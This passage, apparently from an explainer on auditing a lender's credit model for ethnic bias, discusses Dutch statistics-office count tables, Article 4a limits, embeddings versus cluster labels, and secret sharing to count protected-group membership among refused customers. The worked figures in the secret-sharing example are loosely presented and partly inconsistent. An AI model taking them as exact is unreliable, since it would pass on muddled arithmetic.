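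If such a table is available, it may also limit what the lender can do under Article 4a. The exception applies only when other data, including anonymised data, aren't sufficient, so a lender that could get suitable counts would struggle to justify collecting data on ethnicity.

Some detail is lost because Statistics Netherlands rounds counts to the nearest ten and doesn't publish results for groups smaller than ten. The lender's main figures are all multiples of ten, so rounding doesn't change them. But in a cluster of 50 people with 15 refusals, rounding could change the refusal rate from 30% to 20% or 40%.

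Tables of counts also work better for cluster labels than for embeddings. Even if an auditor split each of an embedding's 192 numbers into "high" and "low", there would be far more combinations than customers, so the office would have to train a probe itself and return only its score. Each new question requires a new request, and the lender needs a legal basis for sending its customers' data. An office can also help only with grounds it has on file, which will often exclude religion and sexual orientation.

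### Calculating with encrypted data

Encrypted computation lets two organisations calculate a total without either seeing the individual data. One simple method is secret sharing. Suppose the lender's customers are willing to state whether they belong to the protected group, as long as the lender doesn't see their answers. A customer's device records 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no" and splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, ignoring multiples of 100,000. The device sends one number to the lender and the other to an independent body.

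| Refused customer | Answer | Lender receives | Independent body receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73,140 | 26,861 |
| B | 0 | 51,200 | 48,800 |
| Total, ignoring multiples of 100,000 | | 24,340 | 75,661 |

The two totals add up to 100,001, or 1 after dropping the 100,000. So one of the two refused customers belongs to the group, but neither organisation learns which one. The same sum for all 1,300 refused customers would give 440. The independent body needs the code numbers of the refused customers, but not their names.

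The method keeps answers secret, but customers or an agency must still provide them. The answers are no longer secret if the lender and the independent body combine their numbers. Auditors can't inspect individual records for mistakes, and training a probe this way takes far more computation than adding up counts. Article 4a doesn't specify whether a body that holds only random-looking numbers has "accessed" the data.

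Secrecy is also limited for the most serious proxies. If everyone in a cluster belongs to the protected group, an accurate count reveals that each of them does, however large the cluster is. A statistics office faces the same problem. It would have to blur or withhold the count to protect those customers, so the auditor could no longer show the exact correspondence between cluster and group that a UK court looks for.
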